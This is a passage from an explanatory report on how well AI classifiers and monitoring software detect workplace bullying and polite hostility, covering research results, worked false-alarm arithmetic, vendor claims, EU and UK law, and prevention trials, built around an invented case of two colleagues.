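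Two of the technical faults that Hartmann and colleagues describe would matter to an employer. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have ignored most of a long peer review. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An employer whose alerts fell by half after such an update might mistake the change for an improvement in staff behaviour.

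### What online abuse teaches a classifier

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Daniel wants Ines to leave the department, so the second half of the definition seems to fit him. But Perspective received each text without its sender, its target or the conversation around it. Anyone labeling the remark about the basics from the text alone would probably call it harmless.

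A classifier learns whatever distinguishes comments labelled toxic from those labelled harmless. If the word "idiot" appears in 5% of toxic comments and 0.05% of harmless ones, the model can quickly reduce its errors by relying on it. A word that is equally common in both, as "basics" might be, doesn't help the model tell them apart. Modern classifiers also consider phrases and word order, but they can learn only the distinctions in the labels. If people labelled polite hostility as harmless, or the collection included hardly any, a more powerful model will reproduce the gap.

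The same process produces false alarms. People who attack a group usually name it, so a classifier can learn to score the name itself as toxic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and that it labelled replies objecting to hate speech as hateful. Detoxify, a free alternative trained on Jigsaw's data, comes with a warning that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

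These errors could affect a target directly. If a colleague had openly insulted Ines and she had quoted him in a complaint, a detector might have flagged her email as well as his. An employee who swears cheerfully, or writes in a dialect the classifier handles badly, could set off more alarms than Daniel.

Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and closed competitors may be no better. It outperformed academic models in realistic tests of hate-speech detection, though all of them did badly. It also did poorly at detecting incivility, which is closer to office conduct. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgements did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

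### Condescension without its context

Condescension is a better test of message-by-message detectors than hate speech because it can include praise. Wang and Potts (2019) explain in *TalkDown* that the same friendly sentence can be harmless between friends but insulting when a customer says it to a shop assistant. They searched Reddit for replies that quoted part of a comment and mentioned condescension. Paid workers then judged whether each quoted passage was condescending, which produced 4,992 labelled examples.

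The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, either on the quoted passage alone or on the passage with its surrounding text. They tested it on one dataset with 20 harmless passages for each condescending one, and on another with equal numbers of each. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for condescending and harmless passages.

| What the model received | One condescending passage in 21 | Equal numbers |
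|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage and context | 0.684 | 0.654 |
| Quoted passage only | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Context only | 0.611 | 0.513 |

Wang and Potts call the models with context "far superior", which somewhat overstates gains of 3.4 and 1.4 points. But the test probably understates how much context matters, because the models saw only what the same person had written earlier in the same comment. They had no information about previous exchanges or the two people's relative status, although the paper's explanation of condescension depends on status. Ines bases her judgement of Daniel on months of experience with both.

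The examples also came from people who had objected in public, so a slight could not be included as condescending if its target stayed silent. Many targets at work have good reason to do so.

Most later research concerns patronising language about vulnerable groups, such as a news article that presents wealthy families as the saviours of poor ones. *PclGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Perspective gave such text far lower scores than it gave hate speech, in both English and Chinese. On a collection of English news paragraphs, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 54.3 out of 100, compared with 77.4 for RoBERTa, a smaller and older model trained on labelled examples. Training on relevant labels helped more than general ability did, although RoBERTa may partly have learned the habits of one group of labellers, and newer models could narrow the gap.

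In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) trained BERT on the same English collection. Their best version had a precision of 0.565 and a recall of 0.495 on 1,046 paragraphs, of which 105 were patronising. This means it flagged 92 paragraphs, 52 of them correctly, and missed 53 patronising ones. None of its examples involved one colleague writing to another.

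### Covert harm in invented hiring conversations

Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *They are uncultured*, studied a setting closer to office life. They had eight language models continue a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant. The opening they supplied mentioned the race or caste of everyone involved but did not ask for anything harmful. The resulting 1,920 conversations covered four occupations.

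The researchers looked for seven kinds of harm, including doubts about a group's competence or morality and a reduced chance of getting the job. At least one appeared in 69% of the conversations about caste and 48% of those about race. Most came from the open-source models, while GPT-4-Turbo rarely produced any.

Existing detectors flagged little of this. Perspective's scores were mostly below 0.3, the level at which its documentation recommended human review, and Detoxify's were close to zero. ConvoKit rated the conversations moderately to highly polite. If the researchers submitted whole conversations to Perspective, its 501-character limit may explain some of the low scores, but it wouldn't explain the other tools' results.

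GPT-4-Turbo did much better once it had definitions of the seven harms and some examples. Its accuracy against expert labels ranged from 76% to 93%, depending on the harm. These figures are probably a little high, because Dammu and colleagues used the same 100 conversations to choose the best of 31 sets of instructions and to measure its accuracy.

The task was also easier than judging Daniel. In one example, a speaker says the team shouldn't hire any more Dalits, a group at the bottom of the Indian caste hierarchy, because they are unreliable. That sentence contains no slur, but it is plainly discriminatory. A peer review that calls one analyst's judgement undeveloped gives a reader much less evidence.

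### Newer language models and false alarms

In 2026 tests, detectors still missed far more indirect hostility than open hostility. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested 12 classifiers and language models, which detected 76.8% of ordinary hate speech on average, but only 21.2% to 43.5% of hostility expressed in reasonable-sounding language.

Some of those misses are defensible. Human reviewers who checked a sample of the hardest group agreed that 64% of the texts were hostile, so a detector that matched their judgments would have scored about 64%. The average score for that group was only 21.2%.

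Su and colleagues left false alarms out of the main comparison, which makes it hard to say which detector was best. A program that called every text hateful would have scored 100%, so it would be unwise for an employer to choose a detector by recall alone. The texts were also about social groups, and a reader can often recognise a stereotype from general knowledge. But one of Daniel's remarks may be hurtful because of something only he and Ines know. Hostility between colleagues may therefore be harder to detect than these results suggest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

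Language models can also treat groups unequally. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed only the group named in sentences containing implicit hate and compared the scores. An illustration in the paper shows a model giving the same sentence 0.88 when it concerns Black people and 0.69 when it concerns white people. With a threshold of 0.75, only the version about Black people would trigger an alarm.

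Their remedy detects large differences of this kind and then has the model judge the message without regard to the group. It reduced the disparities in their tests, but the instructions require the model to keep its scores within 0.02 of each other, so closer scores alone don't show that its judgement has improved. In some sentences the group does change the meaning, because a stereotype about one group may not exist for another.

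An employer could give a guardrail such as Llama Guard, which checks text against a written policy, its own definition of bullying instead of relying on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. This might help catch unfair criticism, which is rarely toxic. But if the policy required criticism to be justified, the detector would still need some way to check whether Ines's reports were good.

### Evidence from code review

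In code review, software engineers check each other's changes before adding them to a product. This leaves a written record of colleagues criticising each other's work, so it is one of the closest available settings to Daniel's peer review.

*Are We on the Same Page?* (2025) cites work by Carolyn Egelman and colleagues (2020) on predicting developers' negative feelings about code review at Google, and a study by Emerson Murphy-Hill and colleagues of "pushback" in relation to race, ethnicity, gender and age. Predicting how a developer feels is more useful here than finding rude words, because whether a review hurts doesn't depend only on how polite it is. But a developer's feelings don't establish the reviewer's intent any more than the bullying questionnaires do.

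More recent work shows why wording is unreliable evidence, whether it seems hostile or harmless. A participant in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) said comments can be dry and seem negative, though reviewers mostly don't mean them that way. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers' emotional response depended on how colleagues worded their feedback, and one appreciated a review that began with the good points. When feedback felt negative, engineers often managed their reactions privately, to preserve harmony or improve their code. A detector that relied on angry replies would miss those cases.

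Some conflict isn't recognisable in the comments. Developers interviewed for *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) described hidden conflicts, in which people might join reviews that didn't need them in order to gain more control over the code. Others wrote long explanatory comments. A classifier would probably flag neither, and a long explanation may be what a junior engineer needs. Four of the developers reported losing trust in the review process.

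### Comparing emails in pairs

The most direct test on workplace email is in Akben and Satko's *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research* (2025). They inserted sentences containing microaggressions (small slights, often directed at members of a marginalised group) into half of 1,000 workplace emails. Two people who didn't know how the researchers had built the dataset checked the labels.

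Instead of having a language model score each email, Akben and Satko had it compare two emails and choose the one with the stronger microaggression. They turned the results into ratings with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. If two emails have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected chance that the first will "win" is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

After each comparison, an email's rating changes by *K* × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the email's expected chance of winning, and *K* sets the size of the adjustment. An email rated 200 points above its opponent has a 76% expected chance of winning, so with *K* at 32, it gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses. After enough comparisons, the emails with the strongest microaggressions should have the highest ratings. The researchers then convert the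 ratings into probabilities.

The next table applies the reported precision and recall to a collection of 1,000 emails, half of them containing a microaggression.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Found, out of 500 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.82 | 0.82 | 410 | 90 |
| Language model judging one email at a time | 0.98 | 0.50 | 250 | 5 |
| Random forest, a conventional classifier | 0.71 | 0.84 | 420 | 172 |

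Which language-model method is better depends on the purpose. A researcher studying how common microaggressions are would want the pairwise method because it finds many more of them. An employer planning to question the senders might prefer to miss half of the microaggressions if that meant wrongly accusing very few people. Every method would have lower precision in a real office than the table shows, because far fewer than half of all emails there contain a microaggression.

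Akben and Satko attribute the single-email method's low recall partly to language models' safety restrictions, which can make the models refuse or hold back when they analyse harmful text. Choosing between two emails avoids some of this problem. It may also be easier than judging one email against an absolute standard.

Pairwise comparison always selects one email over the other, so it would put an email at the top of the ranking even if none contained microaggressions. Someone still has to decide where harm begins. The test may also have been easier than real detection, because a sentence that researchers insert into an ordinary email can stand out from the surrounding text. Daniel writes his own emails, and the hostile sentence is often the one that answers the question, so it may be harder to spot.

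### Which negative acts show in a single message

Some acts of bullying never appear in a message, so even an accurate message detector would miss them. The 22 acts in the revised Negative Acts Questionnaire give a rough idea of how many. *Mitigating workplace bullying through authentic leadership* (Al-Laham, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) lists all 22, grouped into work-related, person-related and physically intimidating bullying.

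The table instead sorts the acts by whether an outsider could recognise them in one written message. This classification rests on judgement, and no study appears to have tested it. It assumes that the aggressor acts in writing and fairly openly wherever the act allows it, which makes the acts easier to detect.

| Act, in shortened form | Where it shows | What else an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
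| Ridicule or humiliation over work | One message | Nothing, if it is open |
| Insults about the person, their attitudes or private life | One message | Nothing, if they are open |
| Shouting or sudden anger | One message | Nothing, if it comes by email |
| Violence or threats of violence | One message | Nothing, for a written threat |
| Work below the target's level | Context or repetition | The target's role and skills |
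| Main duties removed or replaced with trivial ones | Context or repetition | Earlier duties and the reason for the change |
| Gossip and rumours | Context or repetition | Whether the claim is true and why the sender shared it |
| Hints that the target should resign | Context or repetition | The history between them |
| Repeated reminders of mistakes | Context or repetition | The earlier reminders |
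| Persistent criticism of mistakes | Context or repetition | The earlier criticism and the work itself |
| Unreasonable deadlines | Context or repetition | How long the task takes |
| Allegations | Context or repetition | What happened |
| Excessive monitoring | Context or repetition | How closely the manager checks others |
| Pressure not to claim sick leave or other rights | Context or repetition | What the target is entitled to |
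| Excessive teasing and sarcasm | Context or repetition | How often it happens and whether it is mutual |
| Unmanageable workload | Context or repetition | All the target's other tasks |
| Withheld information | Omission or no text | Proof that the colleague had it |
| Being ignored or excluded | Omission or no text | Who else the colleague included |
| Being ignored or met with hostility on approaching someone | Omission or no text | A witness |
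| Opinions ignored | Omission or no text | What the target proposed |
| Practical jokes | Omission or no text | A witness |
| Intimidating gestures, shoving or blocking the way | Omission or no text | A witness |

By this count, four acts can show in one message, 12 need context or repetition, and six are omissions or leave no text.

Three of the placements are especially open to dispute. Ridicule is in the first group because open mockery is easy to recognise, but Daniel's remark about the basics is also ridicule, and a stranger would read it as encouragement. Shouting is in the first group because people can send furious emails, though most shouting happens aloud and leaves no text. Gossip is in the second group because a message saying that a colleague has been drinking at work could be malicious, mistaken or a justified safety warning. Someone who wants a detector to flag any damaging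 claim about an absent person might move gossip to the first group. Depending on where these three are placed, between two and five of the 22 acts would show in a single message.

*Workplace bullying and its preventive measures and productivity among emergency department nurses* (Al-Ghabeesh and Qattom, 2019) makes a related distinction between obvious behaviour, such as pushing and blocking someone's path, and concealed behaviour, such as withholding information and excessive supervision. This distinction suits a witness who is present, but for software that reads email, pushing someone is as hard to detect as leaving them off an invitation.

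Four of 22 acts could still make up most bullying if they happened much more often than the rest. Two surveys of nurses in Jordan suggest that they don't. Both asked how often each act had happened, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("daily"). Averaging the published results within each group gives these figures:

| Where the acts show | 205 nurses in two hospitals | 120 emergency nurses in five hospitals |
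|---|---|---|
| One message | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| Context or repetition | 2.23 | 2.06 |
| Omission or no text | 2.18 | 1.99 |

The differences are small, and in the first survey they come mostly from the low figure for violence. Hospital ward staff also work face to face more than people in Ines's office do, so the figures may not apply to people who work mostly by email. But they don't suggest that the acts a detector could recognise are the most common, and even a perfect message-level detector would miss most of the behaviour on the list.

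A message-by-message detector would miss all five of Daniel's acts. His compliment, his peer review and his complaint to human resources are recognizable as aggression only in context. Nobody sent Ines an invitation, so the detector would have none to read, and the email with the late figures may have been friendly.

### After an assistant has rewritten the message

Wording doesn't affect how visible a missing invitation is, and an unreasonable deadline can be set without rude words, so AI drafting matters most for the four acts that can show in one message: threats of violence, ridicule, insults and angry outbursts. Threats are the hardest to disguise, because they only work if the target understands them. The other three depend more on tone, which assistants are good at changing. In the office email game described earlier, models changed the curtest emails most.

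Softer wording can remove an insult or only hide the hostility behind it. If Daniel calls Ines an idiot in a draft and the assistant turns this into a question about her figures, it is correct for the detector not to flag anything.

But Daniel might write in his draft to their manager that Ines is hopeless, then send a version that says he has concerns about whether she is ready for her role. The manager gets much the same message, without the word a detector would have relied on. The insult may remain in Daniel's conversation with the assistant, but a detector that checks only sent emails won't catch it.

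An employer can't distinguish these outcomes by counting alarms. Suppose staff send 100 openly insulting emails a month and a detector catches 80. After they start using assistants, 70 of the 100 emails become polite, and the detector catches 24 of the remaining 30. Alarms have fallen by 70%. If the 70 rewritten emails are now harmless, the office has become a much better place to work. If most still damage someone's reputation, the fall in alarms mainly reflects harm that the detector now misses. Asking staff about negative acts before and after the change would help show which happened.

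No study appears to have run the same workplace emails through a detector before and after an assistant rewrote them. The low scores for AI-generated conversations in Dammu and colleagues' study suggest that a detector would flag fewer emails after the rewrite, but those conversations did not start as rude drafts.

Detectors trained on polite hostility would probably catch some of it. But an honest reviewer can send an assistant the same request as Daniel and receive almost the same sentence, so a detector that flags one will have to flag the other.

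## Looking for patterns of conduct across an organisation

A year of Daniel's conduct towards Ines might distinguish him from an honest reviewer, even though one polite sentence may not. Pattern-level detection means assessing how one person treats another across many messages and events. It works better for detecting bullying than assessing each message separately, because much of the harm comes from repetition. But software that searches a whole organisation for a few aggressors will also raise many false alarms.

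### Counting alarms

This example uses invented figures. A company has 1,000 employees, each of whom receives messages from 20 colleagues, which makes 20,000 sender-recipient pairs. Each sender writes to each recipient 440 times a year, so the company has 8.8 million messages a year, of which 880 are hostile. A detector catches 70% of the hostile messages, which is a generous rate for polite hostility, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

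- Correct alarms: 880 × 0.70 = 616
- False alarms: (8,800,000 − 880) × 0.01 ≈ 87,991
- Share of alarms that are correct: 616 / (616 + 87,991) ≈ 0.7%

About one alarm in 144 is correct. Checking them all at two minutes each would take a reviewer roughly 2,950 hours a year.

Suppose the hostile messages come from 40 of the pairs, 22 from each. The employer counts the flags for each pair and looks only at pairs with 13 or more. This threshold falls between the average for an ordinary pair, 440 × 0.01 = 4.4 false flags, and the average for a hostile pair, 22 × 0.70 + 418 × 0.01 ≈ 19.6 flags.

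If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that an ordinary pair reaches the threshold is

P(13 or more flags) = Σ C(440, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(440 − *k*), summed from *k* = 13 to 440,

where C(440, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages from 440. This comes to about 0.0006, or 12 of the 19,960 ordinary pairs. The same calculation for a hostile pair, with its two kinds of message, gives about 0.99, so the employer finds nearly all 40. About 77% of the alarms are now correct.

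That improvement depends heavily on the detector's errors being independent, but real detectors tend to repeat the same mistake about the same person. Suppose that 2% of ordinary pairs, about 399, include a sender who writes bluntly, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of that sender's messages. These pairs average 22 false flags each, and about 394 of the pairs reach the threshold, so only one alarm in eleven is correct.

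If AI rewording cuts the detector's catch rate from 70% to 20%, a hostile pair averages 8.6 flags, and its chance of reaching 13 flags falls to about 8%.

| Assumptions | Hostile pairs flagged, out of 40 | Ordinary pairs flagged, out of 19,960 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% caught, independent errors | 40 | 12 | 77% |
| 70% caught, some blunt writers | 40 | 406 | 9% |
| 20% caught, independent errors | 3 | 12 | 22% |
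| 20% caught, some blunt writers | 3 | 406 | 0.8% |

Lowering the threshold to nine flags would catch about half of the reworded hostile pairs, but also about 700 ordinary pairs, even if nobody wrote bluntly. Blunt writers might use assistants too, which would reduce the false alarms but not make the hostile pairs easier to find.

Counting by pair also misses some of the behaviour that matters most. Daniel sent his peer review to their manager and his complaint to human resources, so neither would count as a message to Ines. Five colleagues could also mob her by sending five hostile messages each, without any pair reaching the threshold of 13. Adding up everything she received would not help much, because her 8,800 messages would produce about 88 false flags in an ordinary year, give or take nine, and the 25 hostile messages would add only 17 or 18.

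An alarm can be more useful after someone has complained. Suppose that half of complaints are justified and that the unjustified ones are spread evenly across ordinary pairs. With the 70% catch rate and some blunt writers, an alarm about a pair named in a complaint would be correct 98% of the time. But people probably complain more about blunt colleagues than about others. If every unjustified complaint concerned a blunt writer, an alarm would be correct only about half the time, so it would add almost nothing to the complaint itself.

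### What commercial products claim to detect

Several companies already sell software that monitors for misconduct at work. Microsoft's Communication Compliance checks email, Teams messages and conversations with its Copilot assistant. Its template for business conduct includes classifiers for discrimination, profanity, threats and targeted harassment. It also has a classifier for "corporate sabotage", but Microsoft groups this with money laundering and stock manipulation rather than with harm to colleagues.

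By default, investigators see pseudonyms instead of names, and the software takes no action until a person has reviewed the message. Microsoft warns that the software flags some harmless messages, misses some harmful ones, and has only basic coverage of evasive typing, such as swapping letters for numbers. An AI assistant that rewrites an insult as polite concern changes the message far more than swapping letters does.

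Smarsh and Global Relay, which sell archiving and monitoring systems to financial firms, make broader claims. Smarsh's *Agentic AI That Surfaces Non-Financial Risks Early* promises to identify "subtle patterns" of bullying and retaliation that keyword lists miss. Global Relay's *Non Financial Misconduct* advertises detection of coercion, hostile tone and coded language. Its *Communications Monitoring and Risk Management* adds that the company's generative AI reads whole messages and explains each alert. These explanations help reviewers check alerts, but the AI can also give a persuasive explanation for an alert that is wrong.

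Microsoft lists false positive and true positive rates among the measures it uses to evaluate its classifiers, but its overview gives no figures. Smarsh says its software finds three to five times as many conduct risks and reduces alert fatigue by more than 70%. These are relative gains, so an employer can't use them to work out how many alerts are wrong.

An earlier Smarsh brief, from 2022, lists bullying among 50 types of risk that the company's software could look for. Smarsh tried all 50 with one financial client but gave detailed results only for customer complaints. For these, machine learning produced a tenth as many false alarms as keywords and found 2.3 times as many real cases. Complaints are probably easier to recognise than bullying, since unhappy customers usually want the firm to know. A tenfold cut would also still leave many false alarms in the company imagined above, where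 only about one message alarm in 15 would be correct.

There appears to be no published independent test of how well any of these three companies' products detect workplace bullying. In Human Resources Director's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (2026), Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, advises employers to ask vendors for both error rates, ideally verified by someone outside the company, and to check how the software performs for different protected groups.

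The best evidence of how much monitoring helps in practice comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In 2024 the FCA asked wholesale financial firms how they had learned of misconduct such as bullying, discrimination and violence over the previous three years, and 984 replied. Firms had identified 50% of the incidents through grievances and similar formal processes. London insurers and insurance intermediaries had identified 1% of theirs through monitoring. Most of the monitoring systems were built to catch market abuse, and the figures predate much of the current software. Newer tools may do better, but they would still detect only misconduct that passes through the channels they monitor.

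### Using logs to investigate exclusion

When an employee is left off an invitation, a classifier has no text to score, but calendars and email systems record who received what and when. Global Relay's *The AI-Enabled Organization* describes graphs of working relationships, built from how often employees communicate, through which channels and on what subjects. It says that these graphs and timelines can reveal patterns that a keyword search can't. The company doesn't present them as a way to find ostracism, but an investigator could use similar records for that.

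An investigator would do best to compare Ines's treatment with that of people in the same position. Suppose that Daniel organised 30 planning meetings in a year and invited the other three analysts to between 26 and 28 of them, but invited Ines to only 12. If her invitations stopped in March, the investigator could check whether her duties changed or there was a quarrel around then. The investigator could also compare how quickly Daniel replies to each person. A median of two days for Ines and three hours for everyone else would need explaining, though she might just ask harder questions.

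Communication logs can't record a conversation that stops when Ines enters the kitchen, or show who is avoiding whom. If Ines keeps away from Daniel because he is unkind to her, they will exchange fewer messages, just as they would if he were ignoring her. A graph intended to identify healthy relationships could make her look like the difficult colleague because she has few connections.

Searching everyone's logs for exclusion would bring back the problem of false alarms. If 1% of ordinary pairs showed a pattern that looked like exclusion by coincidence, the company with 20,000 pairs would have about 200 to investigate, most of them probably innocent. Logs are more useful for checking a specific complaint, which also means fewer people have to see them.

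### Stored conversations with an assistant

Daniel's conversation with an AI assistant, which he never intended Ines to see, may be the clearest written evidence of what he meant. Illingworth (2026) explains in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that Microsoft's systems log every Copilot interaction and copy the prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. OpenAI's business products also keep logs of prompts and responses. A-Team Insight reports that Global Relay can capture conversations from the business version of ChatGPT alongside a firm's other communications.

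These records can show what doesn't appear in the finished email. Daniel may have told the assistant why he wanted the peer review to sound worrying, or asked it to keep a criticism after it pointed out that he had given no examples. If he says he first saw Ines's figures on Thursday, a prompt from Monday with those figures pasted in would show that he had them earlier. An investigator also has to separate what Daniel wrote from what the assistant suggested.

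An angry draft is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writer may have wanted the assistant to make it fairer. If employers discipline people for such drafts, staff will learn to send the angry version or to calm down somewhere that helps them less. How Daniel used the assistant's answer is better evidence of his intentions than how he felt when he began.

In September 2026, Illingworth wrote that there was still no confirmed case of an employer reading what an employee typed into a company AI tool and disciplining them for it. Employers do search other messages. After one report of misuse at BT's contact centre in Dundee, the company went through three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won unfair dismissal claims and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553. Although the managers had a full record of what people wrote, the judge found that they had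 approached the matter "with a completely closed mind".

None of this helps if Daniel uses a private account on his own phone. His employer would then have only the email he sent, and its investigator normally can't demand the rest. Evidence from other channels suggests people do move their conversations elsewhere. Thomson Reuters reports a survey in which 67% of respondents remained concerned about employees using unmonitored channels. RegTech Analyst's *FCA non-financial misconduct* cites a review of 11 banks that recorded 178 breaches of their communications policies in a year, 41% of them involving directors or senior managers.

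Those figures concern communications in general, not AI, but they suggest that the people with the most power over others do not reliably keep to monitored systems. Stored prompts will therefore expose careless aggressors more often than careful ones, and an empty log is little evidence that Daniel did nothing wrong.

### What monitoring costs

Even a complete archive leaves out much of a working relationship. To compares reading it to judging a film from a few scenes, because a harsh message might be a joke between friends or a manager setting a reasonable limit. He recommends using the software to decide which cases people should review first. That works only if reviewers can see the surrounding conversation and have time to read it, which is doubtful with 88,000 alarms a year.

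Monitoring also changes what people write. Illingworth admits to sending Teams messages that are "dry to the point of dullness" and never putting anything personal into the employer's Copilot. This caution can harm a target, because a colleague who might have written "that was unfair, are you all right?" may say it in the corridor instead. That supports Ines but leaves no evidence that anyone else noticed.

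Robert Hurley, who studies trust at Fordham University, told the publication Human Resources Director that employees who trust their employer may believe that monitoring is for their benefit, while those who don't will see it as Big Brother. The first view is likely to be least common in workplaces where people most need protection from a bullying manager. Hurley wants senior leaders to explain the system face to face and, ideally, to involve employees in designing it.

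The greatest danger for Ines is that the software flags her. After months of slights, she may write to Daniel, "Stop doing this to me," and he may reply that he is sorry she feels that way. A detector would probably rate her message as more aggressive than his. If she also complained about him to a friend on Teams, an employer searching the archive could find a dozen rude remarks by her and none by him.

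Even a target's use of AI can be held against her. Illingworth describes a woman who brought seven allegations of sexual harassment to a London employment tribunal without a lawyer. English was not her first language, and she used ChatGPT to write her witness statement. The other side's objections included her use of ChatGPT and "alleged misuse of AI-Generated content". An employer who could read her prompts would have had far more material to use against her.

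An employer could reduce these risks by limiting a search to the people, dates and subjects named in a complaint, and by having someone outside the department run it. It could give Ines the same access to relevant messages as Daniel. It could also bar managers from searching the conversations of someone who has complained about them, and delete alerts that turn out to be unfounded.

### What the law allows

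Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers doubted whether such systems were reliable and worried about employers' power over workers. The ban covers recruitment, and the European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" to include online work.

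However, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or posture. Freshfields also counts typing patterns as biometric data. The guidelines exclude emotion inferred from written text, and Lewis Silkin (2025) gives the example of a system that analyses the tone of an article. Software that infers from Daniel's voice that he is angry with Ines would therefore normally be illegal in the EU, but software that infers this from his emails would not fall under this ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but also infers the speakers' emotions.

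The Commission's guidelines read the ban's safety exception narrowly, and it doesn't extend to general monitoring for stress or burnout. This may count against an employer who argues that detecting bullying qualifies because it protects health. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban doesn't cover intentions, while Freshfields says the guidelines include them.

Text monitoring can still fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover certain uses in employment. Software that evaluates employees' behaviour may well count as high-risk, though Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment does. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July delayed the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

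Data protection law applies in the meantime, including to text. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several principles of the General Data Protection Regulation by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. It ordered the bank to stop. The authority's reasoning did not depend on the recordings being biometric data, because it treated them as ordinary personal data. Thomson Reuters' *Conduct tech may fail to deliver insights* mentions a series of European fines for excessive surveillance of staff.

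On 1 September 2026, serious bullying of a colleague became a breach of the FCA's conduct rules at about 37,000 non-bank financial firms in the UK. Some vendors use that date to sell monitoring, but A-Team Insight's *FCA Misconduct Rules Put Surveillance Evidence and HR–Compliance Workflows to the Test* points out that the rules don't require firms to scan messages for bullying. The government has also consulted on monitoring technology at work, with options ranging from non-binding guidance to a statutory code or a duty to consult unions first.

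American rules vary by state. Maine requires employers to tell workers about surveillance tools, and Illinois restricts the use of voiceprints and facial geometry. In July 2026, California was considering a bill that would require employers to give notice before introducing AI tools at work. Ines would learn from such a notice that her employer reads her messages, but not how often the software is wrong.

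### Investigating without scanning everyone

An investigator who starts from Ines's complaint doesn't need an archive of 8.8 million messages. Scandinavian employers use a fact-finding method called *faktaundersøkelse*, in which they handle a bullying complaint as part of their duty of care. Alliance Manchester Business School says that Helge Hoel, a bullying researcher there, has trained more than 1,000 people in it since 2014, including staff of the Norwegian Armed Forces and 54 local and regional authorities. That shows organisations find the method usable, but not whether it reaches more accurate conclusions than other methods.

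Putting events in order helps because each of Daniel's acts has an innocent explanation on its own. The investigator should add events that neither Daniel nor Ines mentioned. A run of criticism that began in March looks different if the company advertised a senior post at the end of February, or if Ines publicly corrected one of Daniel's reports that week.

A timeline built only from a complaint will make almost anyone look hostile, because it leaves out the days when nothing went wrong. The investigator should collect every comparable event in the period. If Daniel sent Ines figures twelve times that spring and was late once, the late delivery is weak evidence of hostility. If he was late six times with her and never with anyone else, he has more to explain. The investigator should check Daniel's complaint about her tone the same way.

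A-Team Insight recommends keeping a record of the investigation that includes the original complaint, the relevant messages, the findings and the reasons for the decision. If AI raised an alert, the record should also identify the model or rule, its version and why it selected the message, because without these details neither Ines nor Daniel can challenge the alert.

Software can look for patterns in complaints as well as in messages. SHRM's *Predicting Misconduct* describes a reporting system from the company Vault Platform that encourages employees to report harassment as part of a group. Several people who each had one uncertain incident with Daniel might come forward together. But mobbing is often done by a group, whose members could all complain about Ines. The number of complaints matters less than whether the complainants saw different events for themselves.

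### Appraisals from several people

An employer can also limit the harm one hostile reviewer does by using several reviewers. Suppose five colleagues each give Ines a mark out of 5. Four of them give her a 4, and Daniel gives her a 2. His mark lowers her average from 4 to 3.6 and leaves her median at 4. If he had been the only reviewer, her mark would have been 2.

This protection fails if he influences the others. If two of them lower their marks to 3 after hearing him question her judgement, the average falls to 3.2 and the median to 3. Five reviewers who talk to each other can repeat one person's opinion, so they should write their comments before discussing her, and a manager should ask how each of them knows her work.

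An appraisal form could also require reviewers to support each written criticism with a dated example, as an investigator would. Daniel could still pick an example from Ines's worst week, so she should be able to see it and reply. The form would take longer to complete, and some honest reviewers will probably leave out a fair concern because they can't remember a specific case.

### Trials of bullying prevention

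The evidence on preventing bullying is thin. Cochrane's 2017 review *Are there ways in which workplace bullying can be prevented?* found only five suitable studies, with 4,116 participants. Two of them tested Civility, Respect, and Engagement in the Workforce (CREW), a programme meant to improve how colleagues treat each other.

| Programme | Participants | Outcome | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
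|---|---|---|---|
| CREW, two studies | 2,969 | Civility | +0.17 (0.07 to 0.28) |
| CREW, one of the two studies | Not given separately | Incivility from supervisors | −0.17 (−0.33 to −0.01) |
| | | Incivility from coworkers | −0.08 (−0.22 to 0.08) |
| | | Own incivility | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.05) |
| | | Days absent in the past month | −0.63 (−0.92 to −0.34) |
| Expressive writing | 49 | Own incivility | −3.52 (−6.24 to −0.80) |
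| | | Incivility from others | −3.30 (−6.89 to 0.29) |
| Cognitive behavioural course for employees with learning disabilities | 60 | Being bullied, after three months | Risk ratio 0.49 (0.21 to 1.15) |
| | | Bullying others, after three months | Risk ratio 0.69 (0.26 to 1.81) |
| Policy communication and training | 1,041 | Being bullied | 13.6% before, 14.3% after |

The rise in civility was about 5%. Cochrane rated the evidence for every outcome as very low quality because the results were imprecise and the risk of bias was high. According to the summary for general readers, CREW reduced incivility from coworkers, but the detailed results don't support this because the confidence interval includes zero. The course for employees with learning disabilities may have halved bullying or slightly increased it, and a sample of 60 people was too small to tell which.

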